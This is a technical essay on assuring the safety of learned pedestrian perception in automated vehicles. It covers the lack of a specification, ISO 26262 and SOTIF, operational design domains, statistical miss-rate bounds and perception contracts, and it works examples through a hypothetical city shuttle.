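# Datasets, simulators and scenario libraries as substitutes for a perception specification

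## Why learned perception has no specification and what is used instead

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated limits. It depends on learned perception, which is software trained on examples to identify objects, their positions and their classes from camera, radar or lidar data. Safety engineers normally check software against a specification, which states the required behaviour for every input in a defined set. Nobody has managed to write one for finding pedestrians in an image.

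Nobody can write a specification for learned perception, so car makers, assessors and researchers use surrogate specifications, which serve some of the same purposes. The main ones are the operational design domain (ODD), which declares the conditions in which the vehicle may drive; sets of labelled images; libraries of traffic scenarios; simulators; and robustness properties, which are mathematical limits on how much an output may change when the input changes slightly.

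A driverless shuttle might carry passengers around one city district at up to 40 km/h. A detector must find pedestrians in its camera images, a planner brakes or steers based on the detector's output, and nobody on board can take over when the detector misses someone. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that the automated vehicles then in operation had similar limits, typically keeping to fixed routes or low speeds. Such limits reduce the number of roads and the braking distances, but they don't help define what the detector should count as a pedestrian.

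### Specification, verification and validation

Engineers can write a specification for the shuttle's brake controller. It might require the controller to reach any requested deceleration between 0 and 6 m/s² within 0.3 seconds, which defines the correct response to every request in that range. Verification means checking that a product meets such a specification, while validation means checking that a vehicle built to the specification does what people need on real roads.

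A product can pass verification and still be wrong if its specification is flawed. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter et al., 2012) describes a German Federal Court case about an airbag whose designers had reduced "accident" to "acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction". A pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag opened, and an accident followed. The software did what its specification required, but the specification did not distinguish potholes from crashes.

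Car makers organise both kinds of checking around ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 and is now revising. The standard follows a "V model". Engineers work down the left arm, identifying hazards, setting a safety goal for each, and refining the goals into functional requirements, technical requirements, software requirements, an architecture, modules and code. Each layer is the specification for the layer below it. They then work up the right arm, testing modules against the module design, the integrated software against the architecture, and the vehicle against the safety goals. Each hazard's grade, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), determines how rigorous this work must be. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

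The scheme depends on each layer completely specifying what the layer below must do. This assumption is easy to miss because most software satisfies it. If a requirement does not cover some input, a tester has no correct answer to compare the output with.

### A gap in the V

Spanfelner and colleagues, who worked at the testing organisation TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, made the argument before deep learning had reached production cars. They treat a description of a system as a function f: I → O from inputs to outputs. The description is complete if it gives an output for every input in I, and engineers can verify an implementation only on inputs that have a specified output. For the brake controller, f is the one-sentence requirement. For the shuttle's detector, I is every image the cameras could produce, and engineers have only a list of samples of f, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), which are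 images with the correct answers attached. Even if the list comes from thousands of hours of driving, it covers a tiny part of I and leaves f undefined on the rest.

The order of development adds to the problem. The safety goal at the top of the V-model is about pedestrians, but engineers then choose a general-purpose network type and learning algorithm that could equally be used to sort parcels. Behaviour towards pedestrians appears only when they tune the parameters on the samples, after they have built much of the system. No intermediate layer therefore specifies this behaviour in a form that engineers could test against. A module test can confirm that each artificial neuron computes correctly, but it does not show whether the system will respond correctly to a child stepping out between parked cars.

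The error may not show up in the samples, either. Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of an engineer who fits a line to points that lie almost on a straight line. The fit is excellent, but the true relation is a sine curve that bends away just beyond the last point. They think this engineer is worse off than the airbag designers were. "Acceleration means accident" was a crude rule but a complete one, so someone could have listed beforehand the events for which it would be wrong. With samples alone, they argue, nobody can judge in advance the effect of what the samples leave out, even in theory.

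Five years later Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, applied the argument to machine learning in general. A training set is necessarily incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent what the vehicle will meet. Even a representative set contains few dangerous cases, because they are rare. Training also cannot count as verification, because the training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The model is therefore "correct by construction" on that data, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm, and checking it against the same labels afterwards gives little independent evidence that it is correct.

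Developers hold back some labelled images from training and test the detector on them, which gives much better evidence than testing on the training images. The result is an estimate of the error rate. Salay and colleagues point out that this estimate carries only a statistical guarantee and may differ from the rate on the road. The test shows how the detector performs on images like those in the test set, but it can't show that the detector meets a requirement for other images, because nobody has stated one.

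### Could someone write the rule after all?

Salay and colleagues doubt that a more careful definition of "pedestrian" would get around the problem with samples. They cite psychological research as evidence that rules only partly capture human categories like this one, and that people also rely on examples. Recognising pedestrians may therefore be "inherently unspecifiable".

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) tested the limits of defining a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing upright. Almost anything that fits this definition is a pedestrian, but it excludes a person in a wheelchair, someone with one arm, and someone whose head is behind a lamp post. They also identified what they call the grounding problem, which is that a computer checking the definition against an array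 of pixels needs definitions of "leg" and "arm" too, and these are no easier to supply than the definition of a pedestrian.

This does not prove that no rule exists, so the hedge "may be" is right. For a safety engineer, the detector has to ship without the rule either way. But people can judge single cases. Almost anyone can point out the pedestrians in a street photograph without being able to say how they recognise them. Labelled images are a usable substitute because they collect these case-by-case judgements from people who could not write down the principle behind them.

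Salay and Czarnecki also suggest replacing "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", which they write is not completely specifiable, with "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which could be, with lidar, radar and conventional programming. Because every pedestrian is an obstacle, this stronger requirement is enough if the vehicle only has to avoid people. They concede that it fails where the vehicle must choose which of two obstacles to hit.

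At 40 km/h the shuttle covers ten metres in 0.9 seconds, so it has to react to people while they are still on the pavement and not yet in anyone's way. Classifying them as people helps a great deal in predicting their movement. The claim about obstacles also looks optimistic given the radar example of Spanfelner and colleagues, in which a sensor that cannot measure height mistakes drink cans and gully covers for cars. An obstacle is fairly easy to define as a physical object, but defining it as a pattern of radar reflections again requires samples.

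### What engineers can still write down

Parts of the V model still apply. Salay and colleagues qualify their own argument by noting that a learned component has several levels of specification, some of which meet the standard's assumption. Engineers can state an abstract requirement such as "identify pedestrians" and trace it to the hazard of running someone over. They can also specify the data in detail and verify the collected images against that description. It remains unclear whether the description is complete, so Salay and colleagues accept coverage as a surrogate for completeness, much as software testers already do. Coverage is the share of a declared set of conditions that the data or tests have exercised. Engineers can also write partial rules about the output.

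Marko and colleagues call the training data an "implicit specification" of the requirement. They add that neither the requirement nor the data is mathematically precise, and that perception differs in this way from learned control, where engineers can usually state the desired properties exactly.

Many established verification and testing methods cannot be used without a specification. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the methods that ISO 26262 recommends and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. With no specification but an implementation that people can read, about half of the methods by weight remain usable (0.50 for verification, 0.52 for testing). With a specification but an unreadable implementation, the score is 0.97 for testing and 0.26 for verification. A neural pedestrian detector lacks both a specification and a readable implementation, and they gave no score for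 that combination.

Spanfelner and colleagues had already proposed in 2012 that developers accept some remaining risk and measure it. Developers would identify the factors that disturb a given sensor, combine them in a test suite, leave out sufficiently rare combinations, and estimate with a stated confidence how often the whole vehicle would violate a safety goal. They would then compare that figure with an accepted rate and keep monitoring after release. Salay and colleagues were less hopeful about relying on data alone. They thought it unlikely that more or better training data would ever bring the error rate low enough for hazards with a high grade, and they recommended redundancy, for instance several detectors with different models and training sets.

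### Hazards without faults

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and assumes that the intended function is safe. A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog while its hardware and software work as designed has not malfunctioned. Such cases fall under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These insufficiencies can be in the specification of the function at vehicle level, or in the specification or performance of the electronic elements that implement it. Nobody has written a full specification for a pedestrian detector, so it is hard to say whether a missed wheelchair user is an insufficiency of specification or of performance.

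According to the standard, an insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in a traffic scenario, turns it into hazardous behaviour. A hazardous event occurs when that behaviour happens in a situation where it can hurt someone, and harm follows if nobody involved can control the event. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), an earlier edition since withdrawn, contains an example that fits the shuttle. The software detects a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian and then discards the detection because no pedestrian moves that fast. The insufficiency is the speed filter and the triggering condition is the skateboard. On the shuttle, the hazardous behaviour would be a failure to brake, and with no driver aboard, control would be left largely to the skateboarder. The 2019 edition's countermeasure is a collision-mitigation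 brake whose sensing and processing are independent of the detector.

Developers can miss such hazards if they look only at the ISO 26262 grade. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analysed a hands-off driving feature that should engage only on suitable roads. Because a human driver stays responsible, their conventional hazard analysis rated unintended activation as QM. Their SOTIF analysis still found that severe injuries could occur without any part failing, if perception wrongly reported a suitable road, the feature engaged and the driver let go of the wheel.

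ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. The aims below come from the withdrawn edition, which uses "unsafe" and "triggering event" where the 2022 edition uses "hazardous" and "triggering condition". The shuttle cases are illustrations.

| Area | Scenarios | Aim | Shuttle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Keep or enlarge | An adult uses a marked crossing at noon |
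| 2 | Known, hazardous | Shrink to an acceptable level by improving the function or restricting its use | Low sun behind a pedestrian washes out the image |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Shrink as far as an acceptable effort allows | None available: naming one moves it to area 2 |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | None | None available |

The withdrawn edition requires area 2 to be reduced to an acceptably small level, with matching statistical significance. For area 3, it requires only as much effort as a developer can reasonably spend. That is fair, since nobody can count scenarios that nobody has thought of, but it gives the most worrying area the least demanding target. The withdrawn text describes the areas as a mental model, and their sizes are figurative.

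The 2019 edition was meant mainly for driver assistance and emergency braking. The 2022 edition covers every level of automation, including the shuttle's. ISO opened a working draft of a successor in July 2026. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for components that contain an AI model and, according to Abbaspour and colleagues, complements both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. These documents give developers a structure for finding cases in which the detector fails and for arguing that the remaining ones are rare enough, but none supplies the missing definition of a pedestrian.

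### Three kinds of guarantee

The strength of that argument depends on what the surrogates can support. "The detector passed" can refer to a proof, a statistical bound or an argued claim of coverage, and it helps to distinguish them.

A proof shows that a detector's output satisfies property P for every input x in a formally defined set S. This guarantee is not probabilistic. Robustness properties are the usual candidates because, as Marko and colleagues note, they have a natural mathematical formulation. A typical S is a norm ball containing all images that differ from one labelled photograph by at most a fixed amount per pixel. If the proof succeeds, no such change can make the detector miss the pedestrian in that photograph. The proof does not cover an image of someone in a different coat at the same kerb, because that image is outside S.

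A statistical bound gives confidence 1 − α that the detector errs with probability at most ε on an input drawn from a distribution D. Suppose the shuttle's engineers draw 3,000 pedestrian images independently from D and the detector misses none. Solving (1 − ε)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives ε of about 0.001, so they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. Unlike the proof, the bound extends to images nobody has looked at. But it allows some misses, does not identify which pedestrians the detector will miss, and holds only while images from the district still follow D. In 2020, Marko and colleagues noted that if a pandemic leads everybody to wear masks, developers may have to retrain the detector.

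To claim coverage, engineers list the conditions that matter, test under each, and argue that the list is good enough. Operating domains and scenario libraries mostly support claims of this kind, as do datasets when a developer defends them by the variety of their contents. The coverage percentage can be exact even when the argument for the list is weak. Marko and colleagues say that any division of the world into relevant and irrelevant parts is inherently wrong, because anything physically possible can happen, but that engineers still need the division to get a finite description. If the shuttle's list has five levels of light, four kinds of weather and six degrees of occlusion, it has 120 combinations. A test team can test all 120 and truthfully report complete coverage, even though the list doesn't include a man carrying a mattress.

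## Defining where the system may drive

For an automated vehicle, the list of conditions to test starts with the operational design domain (ODD). *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe) quotes the usual definition, which comes from J3016, the vocabulary of driving automation maintained by the engineering society SAE International. Under this definition, an ODD consists of the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", including limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

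"Designed to function" describes an intention. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, uses similar wording in its scope, but its introduction describes the ODD as the conditions in which the system can drive safely. A manufacturer can decide which conditions to design for, but it needs evidence to claim that the system can drive safely in them, and a safety case relies on that claim.

### Attributes and permitted values

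ISO 34503 sorts operating conditions into three branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. For each attribute, an ODD lists which values are included, which are excluded, and which depend on a condition.

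The standard draws on an earlier British specification, PAS 1883. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) gives units and suggested bands for many attributes. Rain is light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.6 and heavy up to 50. Day means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1. An ODD that permits a broad category permits everything within it, so "rainfall" without a limit includes cloudbursts of over 100 mm per hour. BSI, the British standards body, has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to the ISO standard. The new version, *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

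Khastgir includes the ODD of a real trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It allowed the vehicles to drive only in space shared with other users, in wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm per hour and light or moderate snow, by day or night. An ODD for the shuttle could look similar. Suppose it stays inside one mapped district, never runs in falling snow, and drives no faster than 20 km/h when rain exceeds 2.5 mm per hour. The other limits, with each permitted range divided into four bands for testing, might be these:

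| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Minor road; distributor road; shared space; parking area | Motorways, main radial roads |
| Junction | None; T-junction; crossroads; mini-roundabout | Larger roundabouts |
| Surface | Dry; wet; standing water; leaves or mud | Ice, snow, flooding |
| Temporary structures | None; refuse collection; roadworks; temporary signs | Construction detours |
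| Rain (mm/h) | None; up to 2.5; 2.5–7.6; 7.6–10 | Above 10 |
| Visibility (m) | Above 1,000; 500–1,000; 200–500; 100–200 | Below 100 |
| Light (lux) | Above 2,000; 100–2,000; 10–100; 1–10 | Below 1 |
| Direction of the sun | Ahead; behind; left; right | None |
| Pedestrians within 30 m | 0; 1–5; 6–20; 21–50 | More than 50 |
| Shuttle's speed (km/h) | 0–10; 10–20; 20–30; 30–40 | Above 40 |

Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The speed limit in rain rules out a quarter of them, leaving 786,432. The sun's direction hardly matters below 100 lux, which reduces the number to 491,520. Testing each for one minute would still take 341 days of continuous driving, and an eleventh attribute with four values would quadruple that. Each combination also covers countless images, because it doesn't specify what the pedestrians wear or where they stand. Engineers therefore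 test a selection, usually as scenarios.

### What the domain promises

Every later claim about the shuttle is conditional on the ODD. "The detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand" is short for "if conditions are within the ODD, the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand". Rain of 12 mm per hour is outside the ODD, so the claim remains true no matter how many pedestrians the detector misses in such rain.

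The ODD narrows the set of images the detector will receive, but it doesn't define the correct output for them. The narrowing is also indirect, because the ODD describes streets and weather rather than pixels.

ISO 34503 separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of real conditions where the vehicle will be deployed. It states that in practice no ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain. For example, the district will have hailstorms and street parades even if the shuttle's ODD omits them. Developers therefore also need to promise that a vehicle leaving its ODD will bring itself to a safe stop, which the standards call a minimal risk condition.

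That stop happens outside the ODD. If the shuttle enters a fog bank at 40 km/h and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 5.6 seconds and 31 metres to stop, and throughout the stop it depends on a detector that nobody has shown to work in fog. So the developers have to show that the detector works well enough just outside the boundary, or that the shuttle can stop safely without it.

### Deriving the conditions from data

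Experts normally write the ODD early in development. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose computing it afterwards from recorded operation. Each record is a point x whose coordinates are the measured conditions, and each distinct point xᵢ from inside the domain becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines these functions into one score:

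α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition x scores high if it lies close to at least one recorded point. Each recorded point has a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on the spacing of the records, and isolated points get narrower curves. If a point known to lie outside the domain scores too high, the method repeatedly shrinks whichever curve contributes most until the score is low enough. A new condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold, which the method sets on held-out records so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of them.

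For a real-world test, Christensen and colleagues used two experimental aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose true domains they already knew. They estimated the domains from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states, respectively, and checked each estimate against a million further samples. More than 99% of the samples that the method placed inside a domain belonged there. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of held-out records, the method included only 59% of the permitted samples for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the true domain. The method is therefore cautious and would keep a vehicle from driving in many conditions that it could handle.

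The method is cautious about unfamiliar conditions, which need not be the dangerous ones. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the computed domain shows where data are dense, so it includes any unsafe conditions that appear in the recordings. If the shuttle had driven through fog all winter and avoided accidents by luck, fog would become part of its domain. Someone also has to choose the coordinates beforehand, so the method can't discover an attribute that nobody measured. A street needs more coordinates than these aircraft systems do. In a sparse synthetic test with only five coordinates and a fixed threshold, the overlap between the computed and true domains, where 1 is a perfect match, was at most 0.03 with the default width rule and reached 0.59 with another width.

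### A separate limit for each scenario

An ODD usually sets one limit per attribute for all driving. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of NVIDIA argue that the limit on image noise should depend on what the vehicle is doing. They tested Alpamayo R1, a model that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation of it. They ran it on 1,996 real driving clips, both clean and with eight disturbances, including random pixel noise at strengths of 10, 30, 50 and 70. They set the noise limit at the highest strength that kept the average path error within 15% of its value on clean images.

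The noise limit was 50 across all clips. Among the six scenarios with at least 30 clips, it was also 50 for lane keeping and following a vehicle. It reached 70, the strongest noise tested, for passing, turning right, stop signals and intersections. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit is needlessly strict for these four scenarios.

The evidence for separate limits is weaker than this suggests. On the clips with a scenario label, the average error at strength 70 was 2.214 metres, five millimetres over the budget of 2.209, so the overall limit was 50 instead of 70. The 95% interval for the lane-keeping limit runs from 10 to 70, and the limit for stop signals reached 70 in only 56% of the resampled datasets.

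Their second result is more useful to someone writing an ODD. They took the cases in which a disturbance changed the model's explanation and sorted the resulting changes in its path into six bands of severity. At stop signals, 11.8% of these cases fell into the two worst bands, against 2.9% in lane keeping, although stop signals had the looser noise limit. They therefore propose two entries for each scenario, a noise limit and a share of severe failures. Both numbers describe a planner's path rather than collisions, so neither would transfer to the shuttle's pedestrian detector without new tests.

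### Attributes that suit human readers

City councils, insurers and regulators have to understand an ODD, which is one reason its attributes resemble those in a weather report. Khastgir grades snowfall by how far a person can see through it, but notes that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. The measure therefore suits the shuttle's cameras better than it would suit a radar. Rainfall in millimetres per hour has a similar problem because it is an average over a period and an area. The rate at the vehicle can be much higher, and the effect on a sensor may also depend on drop size.

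A camera-based detector may also depend on things not covered in a weather report, such as a grey coat against a grey wall or the flicker of LED lamps. ISO 34503 lets authors add attributes, but they must first know which ones matter. Pixel noise, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj use it, does describe the image that the model receives, but a dispatcher can't tell by looking out of the window whether today's drizzle corresponds to pixel noise of 30 or 50.

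### Noticing that the vehicle has left

Khastgir requires the system to monitor the attributes of its ODD while it drives, but excludes the requirements for this monitoring from the specification's scope. ISO 34503 also excludes them, as did the draft scope of the newer British guide in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*. A developer must therefore ensure the system monitors the boundary, but these documents don't specify how accurately.

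Practitioners had found this difficult before the ISO standard appeared. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 people at five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. The ODD came up in all seven group interviews. Several participants talked about recognising when the conditions for a function apply (ODD detection) and when they no longer do (ODD exit detection). The paper lists both as challenges because engineers must decide what to detect, how to detect it and how accurately. Participants also wanted a standard way to write ODDs, which ISO 34503 has since provided, though it did not solve the detection problem.

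In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) show what a developer would have to argue, using the example of an automated truck whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. They consider ODD exits inevitable on open roads, so they break the claim that leaving the ODD causes no unreasonable risk into smaller claims. The truck must determine the road type and snowfall correctly, classify the result as an exit, and carry out the stopping manoeuvre. If it fails to recognise heavy snow, it never starts the later steps and keeps driving in weather it wasn't designed for. They suggest tracking, after release, how often the truck misses snowfall.

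The shuttle has the same weakness wherever one sensor both detects pedestrians and checks whether conditions are within the shuttle's limits. Low sun that washes out a pedestrian also washes out the image a monitor would have to use to judge visibility. The problem is worse for the limit of 50 pedestrians, because the shuttle counts them with the detector whose failures the limit is supposed to contain. If the detector misses half of a crowd of 80, the shuttle counts 40, which is within the limit, and keeps driving.

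Other attributes are easier to monitor. Satellite positioning can show whether the shuttle is in its district, a light meter can measure lux, and a dispatcher can suspend the service when snow is forecast. These checks are valuable because they fail for different reasons from the detector. But they are coarse. For example, a weather station two kilometres away may miss a shower over one street.

### Turning a failure into an exclusion

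When tests show that the detector misses people in rain at dusk, the developer can improve the detector or exclude rain at dusk from the ODD. Loba and colleagues list constraining the ODD and changing the sensors as possible responses to missed snowfall, and ISO 21448 also accepts restricted use as a remedy. Restricting the ODD is often the right decision, because a shuttle that doesn't drive in those conditions can't hit anyone in them.

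Excluding difficult conditions also improves the test results without improving the detector. Suppose the shuttle misses 10 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters, and 6 of the misses come from 500 encounters in rain at dusk. With those encounters excluded, 4 misses remain in 9,500, and the reported miss rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,400. The miss rate on the road falls too only if the shuttle reliably stays out of rain at dusk, which again depends on detecting when conditions are no longer within the permitted range.

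An operator can't enforce some exclusions. It can cancel a service because of rain, but it can't control who steps off the kerb. An ODD that left out wheelchair users or people in dark coats would make the detector's record look better while those people continued to cross the shuttle's route. An assessor who finds a new exclusion should therefore check which test failures came before it and how the shuttle will avoid the excluded condition.

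## Deriving perception requirements from vehicle safety

Engineers still have to specify what the detector should do inside the shuttle's ODD. One strategy is to start with a specification for the vehicle, such as "The shuttle does not hit a pedestrian". Any witness can recognise a violation of this requirement, and it can be stated without referring to pixels. Engineers then derive from it how early, how often and how accurately the detector must find people.

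### Specifying the vehicle instead of the image

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) argue for this strategy using ideas from formal methods, the field that uses mathematics to prove that systems meet their specifications. Such a proof needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property that the system must satisfy in that environment. Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible to write this property for a module that distinguishes people from other objects, so they propose to "change the problem" and specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle. For example, the property could require the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. Engineers can define this using positions and speeds, whatever software the vehicle uses. Testers will still want some description of what the learned component should do,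 but they think an approximate one, inferred from observed behaviour, could be enough.

This shifts much of the difficulty to defining E. A proof about the shuttle needs a model of how pedestrians behave and what the cameras record. Seshia and colleagues concede that it may be impossible even to define all the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic. They suggest finding assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for Φ and having the vehicle monitor whether they hold as it drives. This monitoring is as hard as monitoring the boundary of an ODD.

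"Does not hit a pedestrian" is also too strong. If someone steps out from behind a van five metres ahead of the shuttle at 40 km/h, the shuttle will hit them no matter how good its detector is. To define a property that the shuttle can satisfy, the engineers need to calculate a distance.

### The shuttle's numbers

At 40 km/h the shuttle covers 11.1 metres per second. Suppose 0.5 seconds pass between the camera recording a person and the brakes taking hold, and the shuttle then slows at 5 m/s². It travels 5.6 metres during the delay and 11.1² / (2 × 5) = 12.3 metres while braking, or 17.9 metres in total. So the detector must find anyone in the shuttle's path before the shuttle is 17.9 metres away. The ODD limits the shuttle to 20 km/h in rain above 2.5 mm per hour, which reduces the distance to 5.9 metres if the shuttle still slows at 5 m/s².

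Stopping from 40 km/h takes 2.7 seconds, and in that time someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers four metres. The detector must therefore also find people who have not yet left the pavement, and locate them accurately enough for the planner to predict where they are going.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, bases its perception requirement on time to collision. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, the recognition component must identify it if it is a pedestrian. The developers checked the four-second threshold against braking distances at different speeds. At 40 km/h, a vehicle travels 44 metres in four seconds, which would leave the shuttle a generous margin.

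At ten frames per second, the detector receives five images in the half-second the shuttle takes to cover another 5.6 metres. A person visible from 23.5 metres therefore appears in about five frames before the last safe moment to react. Suppose the detector misses a visible pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in all five frames is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the misses are fully correlated, so that the detector sees a person either in every frame or in none, the probability is 10%.

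Real detectors probably fall between these extremes, but even a little correlation between misses is enough to make repeated misses far more likely. Suppose the detector always misses 1% of pedestrians, perhaps because their coats match the wall behind them, and misses the others independently at a rate that keeps the overall figure at 10% per frame. It then misses about 1% of people in five consecutive frames, a thousand times the rate under full independence. A test on unrelated photographs would give a 10% miss rate in all three cases, so testers need sequences of images of the same person to tell the cases apart.

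*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) gives a requirement in this form. The detector must correctly detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of N images, with a detection rate and position error "sufficient to avoid collisions". Engineers can get N, the range and the permitted error from calculations like those above. Without a better basis, they could take the detection rate from human performance.

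### Errors that can cause a collision

If the detector misses a pedestrian at 80 metres and finds her at 40, the miss does no harm. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) therefore want testers to look for errors that make the whole vehicle break its specification. Their example is an emergency braking system that must keep a car at least two metres from any obstacle ahead. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible values, so testers can't check every image.

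Testers analyse the vehicle twice, once as if its classifier were always right and once as if it were always wrong. Situations that are safe with the first classifier and unsafe with the second form a "region of uncertainty", in which perception can decide the outcome. For the shuttle, this region excludes people who never come near its path. It also excludes the person who steps out five metres ahead, because the shuttle hits them in both analyses. Testers then look for errors only among images from the region and check whether each error leads to a violation.

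Dreossi and colleagues tried this on Inception-v3, a general-purpose image classifier, using synthetic road scenes in which they varied the brightness and the position of another car. The classifier failed on one car that was too far away to matter and on another that was slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to risk breaking the two-metre rule. An ordinary accuracy score would count both errors equally.

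### From a crash rate to a miss rate

A safety case also has to show how often harmful errors may occur. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found in *The missing link* that existing safety cases for automated vehicles lacked this argument. One template includes sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing them, but it doesn't show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

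Their own argument starts with a limit γ on the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving is a crash caused by misperception. It assumes that everything else in the vehicle works as designed, and proceeds as follows:

1. Engineers divide the crashes by hazard. Each hazard consists of a traffic situation and the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. The limits for all the hazards, plus a remainder for crashes that nobody identified, must add up to no more than γ.
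2. For each hazard, they multiply three rates: how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur in it, and how often those errors end in a crash. They must also show that misperception can't cause a crash in that situation without those errors.
3. They split the error rate by conditions that affect what the sensors perceive, such as poor light or crowds, and weight each condition by how common it is.
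4. A formula converts the rate for sequences of errors into a rate for errors in single frames.
5. They measure the single-frame rate on labelled data from that situation and condition, and add a margin for sampling error.

The case study also has a speed limit of 40 km/h. A lidar detector processes ten frames per second and must keep detecting a stopped car ahead while the vehicle brakes for it. The detector feeds a tracker, which retains the car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Salay and colleagues calculated from physics and simulation that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, could cause a crash in the worst case. A crash therefore requires the detector to miss the car at least 14 times during the approach, which lasts up to 55 frames.

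| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with 99% margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Limit on the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |

Weighting the two columns by how often each type of scene occurs gives a crash probability of about 1 in 10,000 per encounter. Assuming one encounter every 500 metres, the upper bound for this hazard is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which allows one crash about every 5,000 kilometres. The paper sets no target to compare this with, and the bound is deliberately cautious. For example, it treats every sequence of 14 misses as a crash.

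Nearly 90% of the bound comes from crowded scenes, even though the measured miss rate was lower there, because a sample of only 67 frames leaves a wide margin. If the developer labelled a thousand more crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the calculated risk would fall substantially with no change to the detector. An engineer can use this breakdown to decide what to work on next, but couldn't do so from an average accuracy score.

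The weak point is step 4, where the formula treats misses in successive frames as independent. Salay and colleagues say this is appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector always missed one stopped car in a thousand, the bound would rise elevenfold, to one crash about every 450 kilometres.

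Step 5 relies on labelled data, so the people who label the images decide what counts as an error.

### Perception contracts

Instead of limiting how often perception fails, engineers can limit how far its output may be from the truth. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, write x for the true state of the vehicle, e for environmental conditions such as light, and o(x, e) for the output of the perception system. A perception contract is a map M that assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs and meets two requirements:

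- Conformance: o(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state x and every condition e in the stated sets.
- Correctness: the vehicle always satisfies its safety requirement if perception returns any output in M(x), including the worst one.

If both hold, and the stated states include every state the vehicle can reach, the real vehicle is safe in the stated conditions. Enlarging the sets M(x) makes conformance easier but can admit outputs that cause a crash.

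For the shuttle, x could be the true distance to a pedestrian in its path, and M(x) all reported distances within two metres of x. Suppose the planner brakes when the reported distance is 22 metres or less. In the worst case the reported distance is two metres too long, so it reaches 22 metres only when the pedestrian is 20 metres away. The shuttle may travel another 1.1 metres before the next frame, which leaves 18.9 metres, one metre more than it needs to stop. With a permitted error of four metres, the proof would fail. The contract also doesn't allow the detector to miss the pedestrian in any frame, so a detector that misses 10% of frames can't conform to it.

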